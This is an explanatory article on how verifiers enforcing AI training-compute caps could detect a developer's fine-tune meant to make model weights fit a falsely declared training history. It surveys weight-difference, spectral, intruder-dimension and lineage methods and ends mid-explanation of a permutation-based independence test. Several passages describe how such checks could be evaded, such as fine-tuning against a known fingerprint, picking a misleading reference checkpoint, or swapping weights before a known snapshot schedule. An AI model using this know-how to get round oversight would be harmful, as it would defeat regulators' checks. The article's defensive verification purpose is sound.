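# Detecting a fine-tune meant to disguise how a declared AI model was trained

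## What is a disguising fine-tune, and why would a verifier look for one?

A disguising fine-tune is a short extra training run meant to make an AI model's weights suggest a false training history. The idea is part of research on how governments might enforce rules on AI training, such as proposed caps on the amount of computation that may go into a model. Under such a cap, a developer would report each model and its training history to a verifier (an inspectorate, a regulator or another state), which would check the report. A developer that had broken the cap would have a reason to file a false report and then alter the model to fit it. That alteration may leave evidence that the verifier could look for.

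Such reports are hard to check even when nobody has tampered with the weights. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say the central difficulty is making credible claims about rules that apply to computations, since one state can't reliably see what another state's computers have done. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared (self-reported) uses of AI chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. A disguising fine-tune is meant to undermine the first task. The verifier knows that the model exists and has its weights, but the developer's account of how it was made is false.

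### Weights, checkpoints and training compute

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set how strong the connections between them are. Training adjusts those numbers whenever the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. For a language model, the longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, reason step by step or refuse certain requests, and they usually call these later stages post-training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

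Developers who publish their weights generally publish only the final checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that was released with every intermediate checkpoint, so anyone can see the whole training sequence. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy on code and mathematics, and then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text that the models can handle. Post-training came last. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, everything before post-training took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, and much of that time was spent on repeated runs with different settings.

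Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The usual estimate, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out in the documentation for that research group's database of models, is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights. The 6 has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. Some models use only part of their weights for any given token, and for those only the active weights count.

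### An invented case

Suppose a rule limits training to 10^25 operations, and a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Above that limit, EU law presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the limit. The developer instead declares 10 trillion tokens, which would have taken 6 × 10^24 operations, well under the limit. Before handing over the weights, it trains the model on another 10 billion tokens to make the weights look as if they came from the shorter run.

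That last step takes 6 × 10^21 operations, about 1/3,000 of the real run. A cluster that needed 90 days for the real run would finish this step in about 45 minutes.

The numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion pretraining tokens for the larger one, which has 49 billion active parameters. By the same formula, that pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the invented limit, not counting any post-training.

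The declared and true compute differ by a factor of three, which is about the error Epoch AI allows in either direction even for estimates with its highest confidence grade. A verifier who estimated the compute from the outside, using benchmark scores for instance, could therefore easily fail to tell the true history from the declared one, and would want a more precise method.

A disguising fine-tune might target a compute-revealing signature, a measurable property of finished weights that varies with how much training produced them. A developer might want to shift this signature because a verifier who read it correctly would see that the declared 10 trillion tokens could not have produced these weights.

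Researchers still dispute how good any existing signature is, including the best-known proposal, which relies on quantization. Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but usually reduces quality. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) proposed using this damage to gauge how fully a developer had trained a model, on the theory that heavily trained models suffer more. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) then tracked the damage across hundreds of checkpoints from open models. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage rose early and then stayed nearly flat over about 11 trillion tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. In controlled runs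 on a much smaller model, training on anywhere from 10 to 100 billion tokens led to comparable damage. The learning rate schedule seems to explain most of what earlier work attributed to the amount of training.

They also found that SmolLM3's later training stages changed the measurement, even though nobody was trying to disguise anything. Training on long texts reduced the damage, midtraining increased it greatly, and the tuning that followed reduced it again. A verifier who relied on this signature alone would have trouble, because it tracks compute poorly and routine training also changes it.

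Other properties seem to change less. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how the strengths of the different directions within each weight matrix are distributed, and summarised the shape of the distribution in a single exponent. Pretraining mostly fixed this shape. Llama 3.1 had an exponent near 2.85, and so did Tulu 3, which other developers made by post-training Llama 3.1. The older Llama 2 had a clearly different exponent. Earlier work had linked higher exponents to "over-trained" layers and lower ones to "under-trained" layers, so the exponent may hint at how much training a model received, but it doesn't give a count of tokens. And a shape that survives ordinary post-training might not survive a fine-tune designed to change it.

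Some commercial developers already give false training histories. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that some claim to have trained a model from scratch when they plainly derived it from a public one. Those developers exaggerate their own training, whereas the invented developer understates it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the relevant opponent as one that may gain from breaking a training rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A cheap disguise is useful to such a developer only if the verifier cannot detect it.

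### Fine-tuned, undeclared, deceptive

A verifier who found traces of a late fine-tune in the invented developer's model would need to distinguish three claims before announcing a violation: that the developer fine-tuned the model, that it failed to declare the fine-tune, and that it meant the fine-tune to deceive. Each claim needs different evidence, and an accusation is most likely to go wrong when the verifier moves from one claim to the next.

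Fine-tuning alone doesn't prove that a developer is disguising anything, because nearly every released model has been fine-tuned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Post-training can also involve several stages. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them. A verifier comparing the pretrained weights with the final ones would find a large and complicated change with an innocent explanation.

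Size also doesn't distinguish a disguising fine-tune from an ordinary one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training for Olmo 3 and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, both open models. The hypothetical disguise uses 10 billion. That is about 0.03 percent of its pretraining, compared with roughly half a percent or more for the real models. A verifier who flagged every fine-tune of that size or larger would flag nearly every developer in the industry.

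To show that a fine-tune was undeclared, a verifier needs a trace of a training stage that the declaration omits. The model's weights can supply that trace. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of research gaps, treats what modifications a model "has undergone since its original release" as a normal forensic question. Two recent papers test similar cases. In one setting of *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a seller passes off a fine-tuned image model as the untouched original, and an auditor who can only send it requests and look at the pictures has to decide whether it is the original. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a platform that secretly tunes a language model to give needlessly long answers. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models in its experiments, the change was so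 marked that every test caught it after about one observation.

Those results apply only partly here. Both auditors work only from outputs, so a verifier with the weights would have an advantage over them. But both auditors also know the original model and can compare the suspect model with it. The hypothetical developer's verifier can't do this, because the developer is lying about the pretrained model that the verifier would need for the comparison.

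Intent is even harder to establish, because weights record the result of training but not the reason for it. If a fine-tune lowers quantization damage, the developer may have wanted to fake a shorter run or to make the model run well on cheap hardware, and the measurements could be the same either way. A verifier can learn more by comparing the suspect model with models whose histories are known and undisguised, to see how often ordinary fine-tuning shifts the same measurements in the same direction by the same amount. It can also look outside the weights, to the data and code of the suspicious run, internal messages, or the testimony of staff, which Baker and colleagues count among the more readily available kinds of verification.

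A verifier needs a baseline because a supposed mark of disguise might also appear in models whose developers had nothing to hide. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a similar problem in tracing descent. Training leaves a pattern in products of a model's weight matrices, but independently trained models share it, so the pattern alone doesn't show that two models are related. The method had to separate this common part from a part specific to each checkpoint before anyone could use it to infer descent.

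A developer might leave a fine-tune out of its report through bad record-keeping, with no intent to deceive. Another might declare the disguising run but call it safety tuning, in which case the training record would be complete and only the stated purpose would be false. A search for undeclared stages would catch the first developer's mistake but miss the second developer's deceit.

### What the verifier can compare

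How much a verifier can learn from the weights depends on what else it has. It can learn the least when it has only the final weights. It can measure the declared model's matrices and compare the results with those of other models, but without an earlier checkpoint to subtract, it cannot isolate how the last 10 billion tokens of training changed the weights. It can detect the disguise only if the fine-tune left something unusual in the final weights, or shifted one signature but not another.

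In the next case, the developer also supplies a reference checkpoint, an earlier set of weights from the same model. The verifier can subtract one set from the other, matrix by matrix, and study the weight difference, which reflects everything done to the model between the two. This helps, but the developer picks the checkpoint, and a dishonest developer will pick one that supports its false account. The verifier therefore has to check whether the checkpoint is a true ancestor of the declared model and whether the difference looks like the declared post-training.

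A verifier is in the strongest position when it has a checkpoint that the developer did not choose. This might be an earlier public release, a copy that the developer deposited before it had any reason to cheat, or a snapshot of the weights captured from the chips during training, as in Shavit's proposal for monitoring compute. Under that proposal, the chip's built-in software would save copies at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. One chip holds only a slice of a large model, so a single snapshot may allow only a partial comparison.

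A snapshot's usefulness also depends on when it was taken. Shavit points out that a snapshot from before the compute limit doesn't show a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. In the invented case, that applies to any snapshot from the first 16.7 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens. An early snapshot would also be of little use for finding the disguise, because most of the difference between it and the final weights would come from ordinary pretraining. A snapshot from the last hours of the real run would be far better, since very little except the 10 billion disguising tokens would separate it from the declared model. Records of the training data could help a verifier in any of these positions, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways for a developer to prove which data produced a set of weights.

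As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the full scenario, in which someone trains a model past its declared amount, fine-tunes it to resemble a shorter run, and gives the weights to examiners who must find the disguise. The nearest experiment is in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which introduces a fingerprint for tracing a language model's ancestry and then fine-tunes two models specifically to defeat it. When the attacker knew which inputs the check would use, the fingerprint's score collapsed. This is good evidence that a light fine-tune can defeat a forensic measurement it targets. But the fingerprint doesn't measure how long a model was trained, and the experiment didn't test whether the attempt to remove it left marks that an examiner could find.

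## What does a fine-tune leave in the weights?

The most direct trace of a fine-tune is the weight difference. If W₀ is a weight matrix in the reference checkpoint and W is the same matrix in the declared model, it is

ΔW = W − W₀.

A large model has hundreds of these matrices, each with millions of entries, and a single entry means little by itself. Researchers therefore break the difference up with a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

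ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits the weight change into pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece takes the part of a layer's input that lies along one direction, v, and turns it into output along another direction, u. The vectors u and v are called singular vectors, and the singular value σ is the piece's strength. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, called its "energy", so the strongest piece's share of the energy is its squared singular value divided by that sum.

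### Three ways of training, three kinds of difference

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and inexpensive fine-tuning method, leaves the mark that is easiest to recognize. It freezes the original matrix and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A. However long the training lasts, the difference BA has a rank of at most r, the width of the thin matrices. r is often 16 or 64, while the full matrix could have a rank of 4,096. If a verifier subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds 16 large singular values, with the rest small enough to be rounding error, they can be fairly confident that the developer used LoRA.

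Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The change is strong in a few directions and weak in very many others, so its rank depends on how one measures it. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fully fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. When every singular value above 1 percent of the largest is counted, the weight differences had 97 percent of the maximum rank, close to the 99.6 percent for pure noise. But the strongest direction held 4.2 percent of the energy, against 0.6 percent in noise. Stable rank, which divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction, was 4.5 times lower than for noise. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen released pairs of models.

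Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of four models before and after this kind of training and found differences with more than 99 percent of full rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes how the singular values start with one large value, drop quickly, then decline slowly in a nearly straight line. Some of the apparent rank may be an artefact, though. Altaf calculated that rounding error could account for much of the rank found by a simple count in two late training stages of OLMo 2, an open model.

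Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning, but only 6 to 15 percent through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This comparison depends heavily on how computers store numbers. Most models use a format called bf16, which keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that amount may vanish when the weight is saved.

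Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced this fixed tolerance with one based on the spacing between values the number format can represent. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did, at 36 to 92 percent compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent. When they raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged under reinforcement learning did change, because the earlier updates had been too small for the format to record.

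Supervised fine-tuning can look just as sparse. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters moved only 8 to 35 percent of the weights by more than a millionth. In Altaf's first round of runs, which kept the weights in bf16 throughout, 77 to 98 percent of weights stayed fixed. With a more precise format, at most one weight in 100,000 did. So a verifier would need to know the number format and the learning rate before concluding from mostly unchanged weights that the developer used reinforcement learning.

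Which weights reinforcement learning changes may be more informative than how many it changes. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in one layer across five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The overlap between runs (shared changed positions divided by all changed positions) was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns. A verifier could in principle rerun honest reinforcement learning from the reference checkpoint and check whether the declared model's weights changed in similar places, though nobody seems to have tried this as a test for undeclared training.

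Fine-tunes vary widely in how much they change the weights. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a full fine-tune that moved a model's weights a distance of 6.34, about 0.4 percent of their overall length of 1,427.2. A LoRA fine-tune in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) shifted the weights of 120-billion-parameter models by only about 0.003 percent. *NormTune* (2026) likewise found that LoRA and similar methods change the weights much less than full fine-tuning does, even at rank 256.

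Studies agree less on where in the network the change falls. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes from reinforcement learning were spread evenly over the layers, except for the small normalization weights, which hardly changed. In the 120-billion-parameter case, more than half of the change was in the last third of the model, and in *NormTune* the low-rank methods fell furthest behind full fine-tuning in the early layers. Storage format also affects the location, since a group of components that accounted for 43 percent of the change in the large model's bf16 version did not change at all in its 4-bit version. *Altair-Nidhogg* reports that 81 percent of the token embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) were identical to the last bit after fine-tuning, compared with only 6 or 7 percent of the weights in three sampled layers. Most of the vocabulary probably never appeared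 in the fine-tuning data, which would explain the unchanged embeddings.

Researchers disagree most about what happens to the original matrix's singular values and vectors. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves them and supervised fine-tuning distorts them. According to figures quoted in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), reinforcement learning shifts the singular values by 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ of the size of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning shifts them by orders of magnitude more. In *ISO* (2026), the singular vectors rotated mildly under reinforcement learning, while under supervised fine-tuning many became nearly orthogonal to the originals. But *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that both methods left the singular values almost intact and rotated the vectors in virtually the same way.

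Part of the conflict may come from how *ISO* matches singular vectors. It pairs them by rank, comparing the tenth vector before training with the tenth after it. If two vectors have nearly equal singular values, a tiny change can swap their ranks, and *ISO* then compares unrelated vectors. The length and learning rate of the training runs probably matter as well. For now, a verifier shouldn't treat rotated singular vectors as proof of one method or the other.

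None of these measurements shows what a fine-tune was for. Altaf tested this by training on different material with the same settings. Instruction data, Wikipedia articles and computer code changed the weights in much the same shape. Training on human preferences gave the same shape and directions whether the preference labels were intact or half of them had been swapped at random, which left nothing to learn from them. Wikipedia text with its words shuffled gave the most concentrated differences. An unusual concentration might therefore suggest unusual data, but a strong leading direction is normal.

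Weight differences seem to carry information about particular datasets. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) made 36 fine-tunes of one small model on 18 datasets from five fields, such as medicine and code. A classifier given the sizes and singular values of the weight differences identified the field of a dataset it had not seen only 42 percent of the time. Chance was 20 percent, which fell within the more cautious of two error estimates. The classifier also labelled all five adapters of rank 64 as medical, because changing the rank shifts the measurements. But when it had already seen another run on the same dataset, it identified that dataset every time. A verifier might therefore check a declared fine-tune by repeating it on the declared data and comparing the two weight differences. However, Rane held everything except the data nearly constant, so the verifier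 would need to know a real developer's settings just as exactly.

The weight difference is most useful for checking a specific claim in the invented developer's declaration. If the declaration lists only a rank-16 LoRA fine-tune after the reference checkpoint, a difference with hundreds of strong directions contradicts it. If it lists a large supervised fine-tune, the effect of the extra 10 billion tokens could be hard to distinguish from the large, dense difference that such a fine-tune is expected to produce.

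### Intruder dimensions

A low-rank update can also leave a mark on the fine-tuned matrix itself. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA often introduces "intruder dimensions", strong singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones. To find them, they decompose the matrix before and after fine-tuning and compare each of the ten strongest vectors from the fine-tuned matrix with every original vector. They measure resemblance by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. A vector counts as an intruder if even its best match falls below a chosen cutoff.

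In LLaMA2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders after LoRA fine-tunes with ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning, which slightly adjusted directions the model already had. A LoRA fine-tune with a rank of 2,048 also had no intruders and behaved like full fine-tuning. The intruders grew stronger as training went on and made the model lose some of its earlier abilities. When the researchers weakened them, the model regained much of its performance on ordinary text and lost little on the new task.

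Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Imagine adding one new direction to a matrix and slowly turning up its strength. At first the new direction dissolves into the thousands of existing ones, and no singular vector of the sum points along it. Past a critical strength it breaks away with a singular value above all the rest. The critical strength depends only on the original matrix's singular values. For a square matrix with p of them, it is

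θ* = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the p singular values,

and z is a point just above the largest one. (A matrix with unequal sides needs a small correction.) Dividing θ* by the strength of the strongest direction in a LoRA update gives the factor by which one would have to scale the update for an intruder to form. Below 1, the intruder should already be there.

The derivation assumes that the new direction has no particular alignment with the old ones, which may not hold for trained updates. Xie and Alanwar therefore trained 18 LoRA adapters on seven models of different designs. In 9,840 scans of individual layers, they scaled each update over a hundredfold range and recorded the scale at which the first intruder appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one in 82 percent of the scans. On six adapters that other people had trained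 and posted online, the figure was 81 percent.

Thresholds within one adapter cluster together, so guessing the adapter's observed median for every layer would have scored 83 percent, slightly better than the formula's 82 percent. But finding that median requires running the scans first, and a single value per adapter can't identify which layers are most at risk. The formula can rank the layers. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked the layer with the intruder as closer to its threshold, or further past it, 89 percent of the time on average (an AUC of 0.89). Real intruders usually appeared at somewhat lower strengths than the formula predicted.

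The theory explains why full fine-tuning does not produce intruders. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps, the changes spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, respectively. The strongest new direction typically reached only 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the strength needed to produce an intruder, and all 420 layers stayed below that threshold. The same total change concentrated in a few directions would have produced intruders.

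A developer who disguised a model with a strong LoRA run might therefore leave intruder dimensions, but one who used full fine-tuning almost certainly wouldn't. Even LoRA doesn't always leave them. With identical settings at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91 percent of the layers of Mistral-7B and in none of those of OLMo-2-7B, and halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share of layers past the threshold to 27 percent. Intruders are good evidence of a low-rank fine-tune, which may be innocent, but a verifier learns very little from their absence.

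Finding intruders also requires the original weights, since an intruder is a direction that the original lacks. A verifier who has those weights can do better by subtracting them from the fine-tuned weights. The OLMo adapters left no intruders, but the difference between each matrix before and after fine-tuning would still have had a rank of at most 256.

### The value of a reference checkpoint

A simple example shows how much subtraction can help. If the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are independent random noise of typical size s, its singular values reach about 2 × 64s, where 64 is the square root of 4,096. At that upper edge, φ in the formula above equals 1/(64s), so a new direction of strength θ added to the matrix stands out once θ exceeds about 64s.

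If the verifier has only the final weights, with a spread of s = 0.02, the fine-tune must add a direction with a strength of at least 1.28 to stand out. If the verifier subtracts a recent checkpoint, and all the other training since then has moved the weights by a random amount with a spread of s = 0.0001, the critical strength falls by a factor of 200, to 0.0064.

A change with a strength of 0.0128 falls between the two critical strengths. It has only a hundredth of the critical strength for the raw weights, so it doesn't show up in their singular values. But it has twice the critical strength for the weight difference, where it would appear as a singular value of about 0.016, above the noise's maximum of 0.0128. The matching singular vector would point close to the true direction, with a cosine of about 0.87.

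The ratio of the two spreads is realistic, because 0.0001 is 0.5 percent of 0.02 and the full fine-tune in *Altair-Nidhogg* moved the weights by about 0.4 percent. If the checkpoint were an early one and the weights had moved by 0.01 since then, instead of 0.0001, the critical strength would be 0.64 and most of the advantage would be gone.

The absolute numbers are only illustrative, because real weights are not independent noise. Their singular values are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. In one type of matrix in OLMo-2, Xie and Alanwar found a largest value 3.7 times the top of the main group. Altaf showed that weight differences have strong directions after any ordinary fine-tune, so a direction that rises above random noise may still look like the result of honest training. The example also assumes the case most favourable to the verifier, in which the whole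 disguise is concentrated in one direction. A full fine-tune would spread it over hundreds. Searches for hidden backdoors rely on this concentration when they read a model's secret trigger from the leading directions of the weight difference.

All of this assumes that the reference checkpoint is what the developer claims. Altaf came across a wrong one by accident. The released supervised fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B should descend from the released base model, but the cosine between their weights was 0.00, so they didn't share a starting point. A different published checkpoint matched at 0.995 and was presumably the real parent. The difference between the fine-tuned model and the unrelated base still looked like a fine-tune, with a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the real fine-tune and 0.336 for noise. A verifier who studied only the shape of the difference would have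 missed the mistake, but computing the cosine first would have revealed it.

In the invented case, the same cosine could expose a subtler trick, in which the developer presents its real checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens as the end of pretraining. That checkpoint is a true ancestor of the declared model, so it would pass a test of ancestry. But the two are separated by another 20 trillion tokens of training, while the declaration allows for only ordinary post-training. Altaf measured cosines of at least 0.99 between seven released models and their base models. For specialist mathematics and coding models, which had gone through far more training after the base, the cosines were only 0.20 to 0.60. A cosine in that lower range would be hard to explain by a short post-training stage. It would not show how many tokens were missing, since the learning rate also affects how far the weights move.

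### Working from the final weights alone

Without an earlier checkpoint to subtract, the verifier has to look for the fine-tune in the singular values of the finished model, which fine-tuning barely changes. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compared the singular values of LLaMA3-8B before and after fine-tuning on a set of common-sense questions. The two sets of values largely overlapped, and only the top values had grown. The verifier can't identify that growth from the finished model alone, because a large top value could equally be one of the outliers that pretrained matrices already have.

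Weyl's inequality explains this insensitivity. Adding a difference to a matrix can't move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the difference, and fine-tuning differences are small. Altaf added random noise to a model, of the same size as a real post-training change, and measured the effective rank of its weights, a common summary of the whole set of singular values. The effective rank hardly changed, although in one case the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60 percent to 5. A measure that barely changes when a model is damaged this badly is unlikely to reveal a careful fine-tune. The same insensitivity would help a verifier who wanted to measure the original pretraining, and it is consistent with the near-identical spectral exponents of Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which was post-trained from it.

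A verifier can sometimes reconstruct the missing checkpoint. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows how to do this from several LoRA fine-tunes of the same hidden original. Each fine-tuned matrix equals the original plus its own low-rank change. The method, Spectral DeTuning, averages the fine-tuned matrices to get a first guess at the original. It subtracts this guess from each fine-tuned matrix and keeps only the r strongest directions of what remains as an estimate of that model's change. It then subtracts the estimated changes from the fine-tuned matrices, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. Starting with a lower r and raising it in steps makes the process faster and more accurate.

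Five fine-tunes were enough to recover the original weights of an image classifier and of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The language model Mistral-7B took 12 after supervised fine-tuning and 8 after preference training. In the supervised case, the typical squared error per weight was about 10⁻¹⁶·⁵, compared with about 10⁻⁸·⁷ for a single fine-tuned model. The verifier doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. The difference between two fine-tunes of the same original has a rank no greater than the sum of their separate ranks, and by comparing all the pairs, Horwitz and colleagues worked out every rank correctly in hundreds of combinations. The same comparison can detect a fine-tune of a different original. When they added a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set from version 1.5, its difference from each of the others had full rank.

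This method would work against the invented developer only in special circumstances. It needs several LoRA fine-tunes, and Horwitz and colleagues left recovering weights from fully fine-tuned models as an open problem. It also recovers whatever model the fine-tunes have in common. If the developer disguised its model before making the LoRA variants, the verifier would recover the disguised version. If the developer released variants for uses such as medicine and law before disguising the model, the verifier would recover the undisguised weights and could use them as a late reference checkpoint.

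A related kind of reconstruction is possible when a developer merges several sets of weights into one model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovers the recipe of a merge from small samples of the weights, taken from the same positions in every model. It finds the proportions that best reproduce the merged model, requiring them to sum to one. Fine-tunes of the same base are almost identical (their cosines are 0.99 or higher), so without this requirement, what they share would dominate the fit. With it, the fit depends only on their differences from the base, which point in clearly separate directions. For one merged model with a published recipe, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the true ones. However, the verifier must already have the candidate ingredients, and a secret checkpoint would not be among them.

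### Which model came first?

A developer might also lie about the order of two models, for example by altering the finished model and presenting the result as an earlier checkpoint. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's can't expose this, because the difference has the same size and singular values whichever model the verifier subtracts.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked for a property of the weights that changes steadily in one direction during training. They chose kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. In their models, kurtosis rose during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning, so when one model was fine-tuned from another, the one with higher kurtosis should be the parent. Their method, MoTHer, combines this rule with the distances between models' weights to reconstruct a whole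 family tree. They tested it on more than 500 models, most of them image classifiers. Among five families of fully fine-tuned models, it recovered three trees perfectly and got 85 percent of the links right in the other two, where kurtosis gave the wrong direction.

Because kurtosis moves in opposite directions in the two stages, a verifier using MoTHer has to know which kind of training separates the models before determining which is older. Horwitz and colleagues think it reasonable to assume this is known for public models. In a dispute over a false training history, the kind of training is also in dispute, and a verifier who relies on the developer's own label could simply reproduce the developer's account.

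Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, avoid that problem by using a third related model as a witness. Suppose a parent model has two children, fine-tuned on different things. The directions from the parent to its two children are roughly at right angles, while the directions from one child to the parent and to the other child partly align, because both involve undoing the first child's fine-tuning. If the two fine-tunes made equally large and unrelated changes, the cosine between the directions is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from the child. To tell which of two models is the parent, the test computes the cosine from each model, between the directions to the other model and to the witness, and identifies the one with the lower value as the parent.

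Across 176 language models in 16 families, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3 percent of decisions. A variant that compares only the 16 strongest directions of each difference found the original base model in all 16 families. The method was weaker at telling a parent and child from two siblings, averaging 82.4 percent accuracy across the two types of pair. The correct answers came from the models' public descriptions, so any false description would be treated as correct.

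Li and colleagues also derived the condition under which the rule works. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes as seen from the parent, and λ the size of the tested child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The parent has the lower value only if

ρ < λ/2.

This condition is easy to satisfy for two ordinary fine-tunes of similar size, but it becomes strict when the change under test is small, as it would be with a light disguise. If that change is a tenth the size of the witness's, λ is 0.1 and the rule fails once ρ reaches 0.05. For instance, when ρ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.1 from the parent and 0 from the child, so the test wrongly identifies the child as the parent. A verifier should therefore choose a witness whose own fine-tune was about as light as the suspected one, or lighter.

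An outside party without the weights can still learn something about the order in which models were fine-tuned. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that each model assigns to given answers as evidence. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants tend to inherit the rise. On 25 small family trees, the paper's main method identified the right parent for 74 percent of models when it could use the actual training examples, and for 56 percent when it had only similar ones. Guessing would have scored 12 to 17 percent. With access to the weights, plain distances between them recovered every link in every tree, but not which model in each link was the parent.

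Ogawa and colleagues assume that the verifier knows every kind of fine-tuning involved and that the collection contains every model in the tree. The second assumption fails in the invented case because the developer withheld the model from just before the last 10 billion tokens.

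## How can a test show that two models began from the same weights?

A verifier can learn something from subtracting one model's weights from another's only if the models are related. In Altaf's OLMo 2 example, the cosine similarity between weights was enough to expose the wrong parent. Other cases are less clear, because long further training can move a true descendant's weights far from its ancestor's. A verifier who accuses a developer of submitting a false predecessor should also be able to say how often the same result would occur by chance.

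Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show in *Independence Tests for Language Models* how to calculate that probability exactly. Their null hypothesis (the claim the test is meant to refute) is that the two models started from separately drawn random weights. The test treats everything else about training as fixed, including the data and its order, so two models trained on the same text in the same order still count as independent if their initial weights were drawn separately.

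### Shuffling the hidden units

Each layer of a typical language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is made of thousands of hidden units. The 7-billion-parameter Llama design has 11,008 per layer. A unit's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the layer's output. The order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the model computes.

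Before training, the computer draws every unit's weights from the same random distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely. Ordinary training preserves this symmetry because the update to a unit depends on its weights and the data, not on its position in the list. If the same initial units had been drawn in a different order, the same training would have produced the same finished model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy of the finished model was therefore just as likely to come out of training as the real one. The verifier can make thousands of these copies without training anything.

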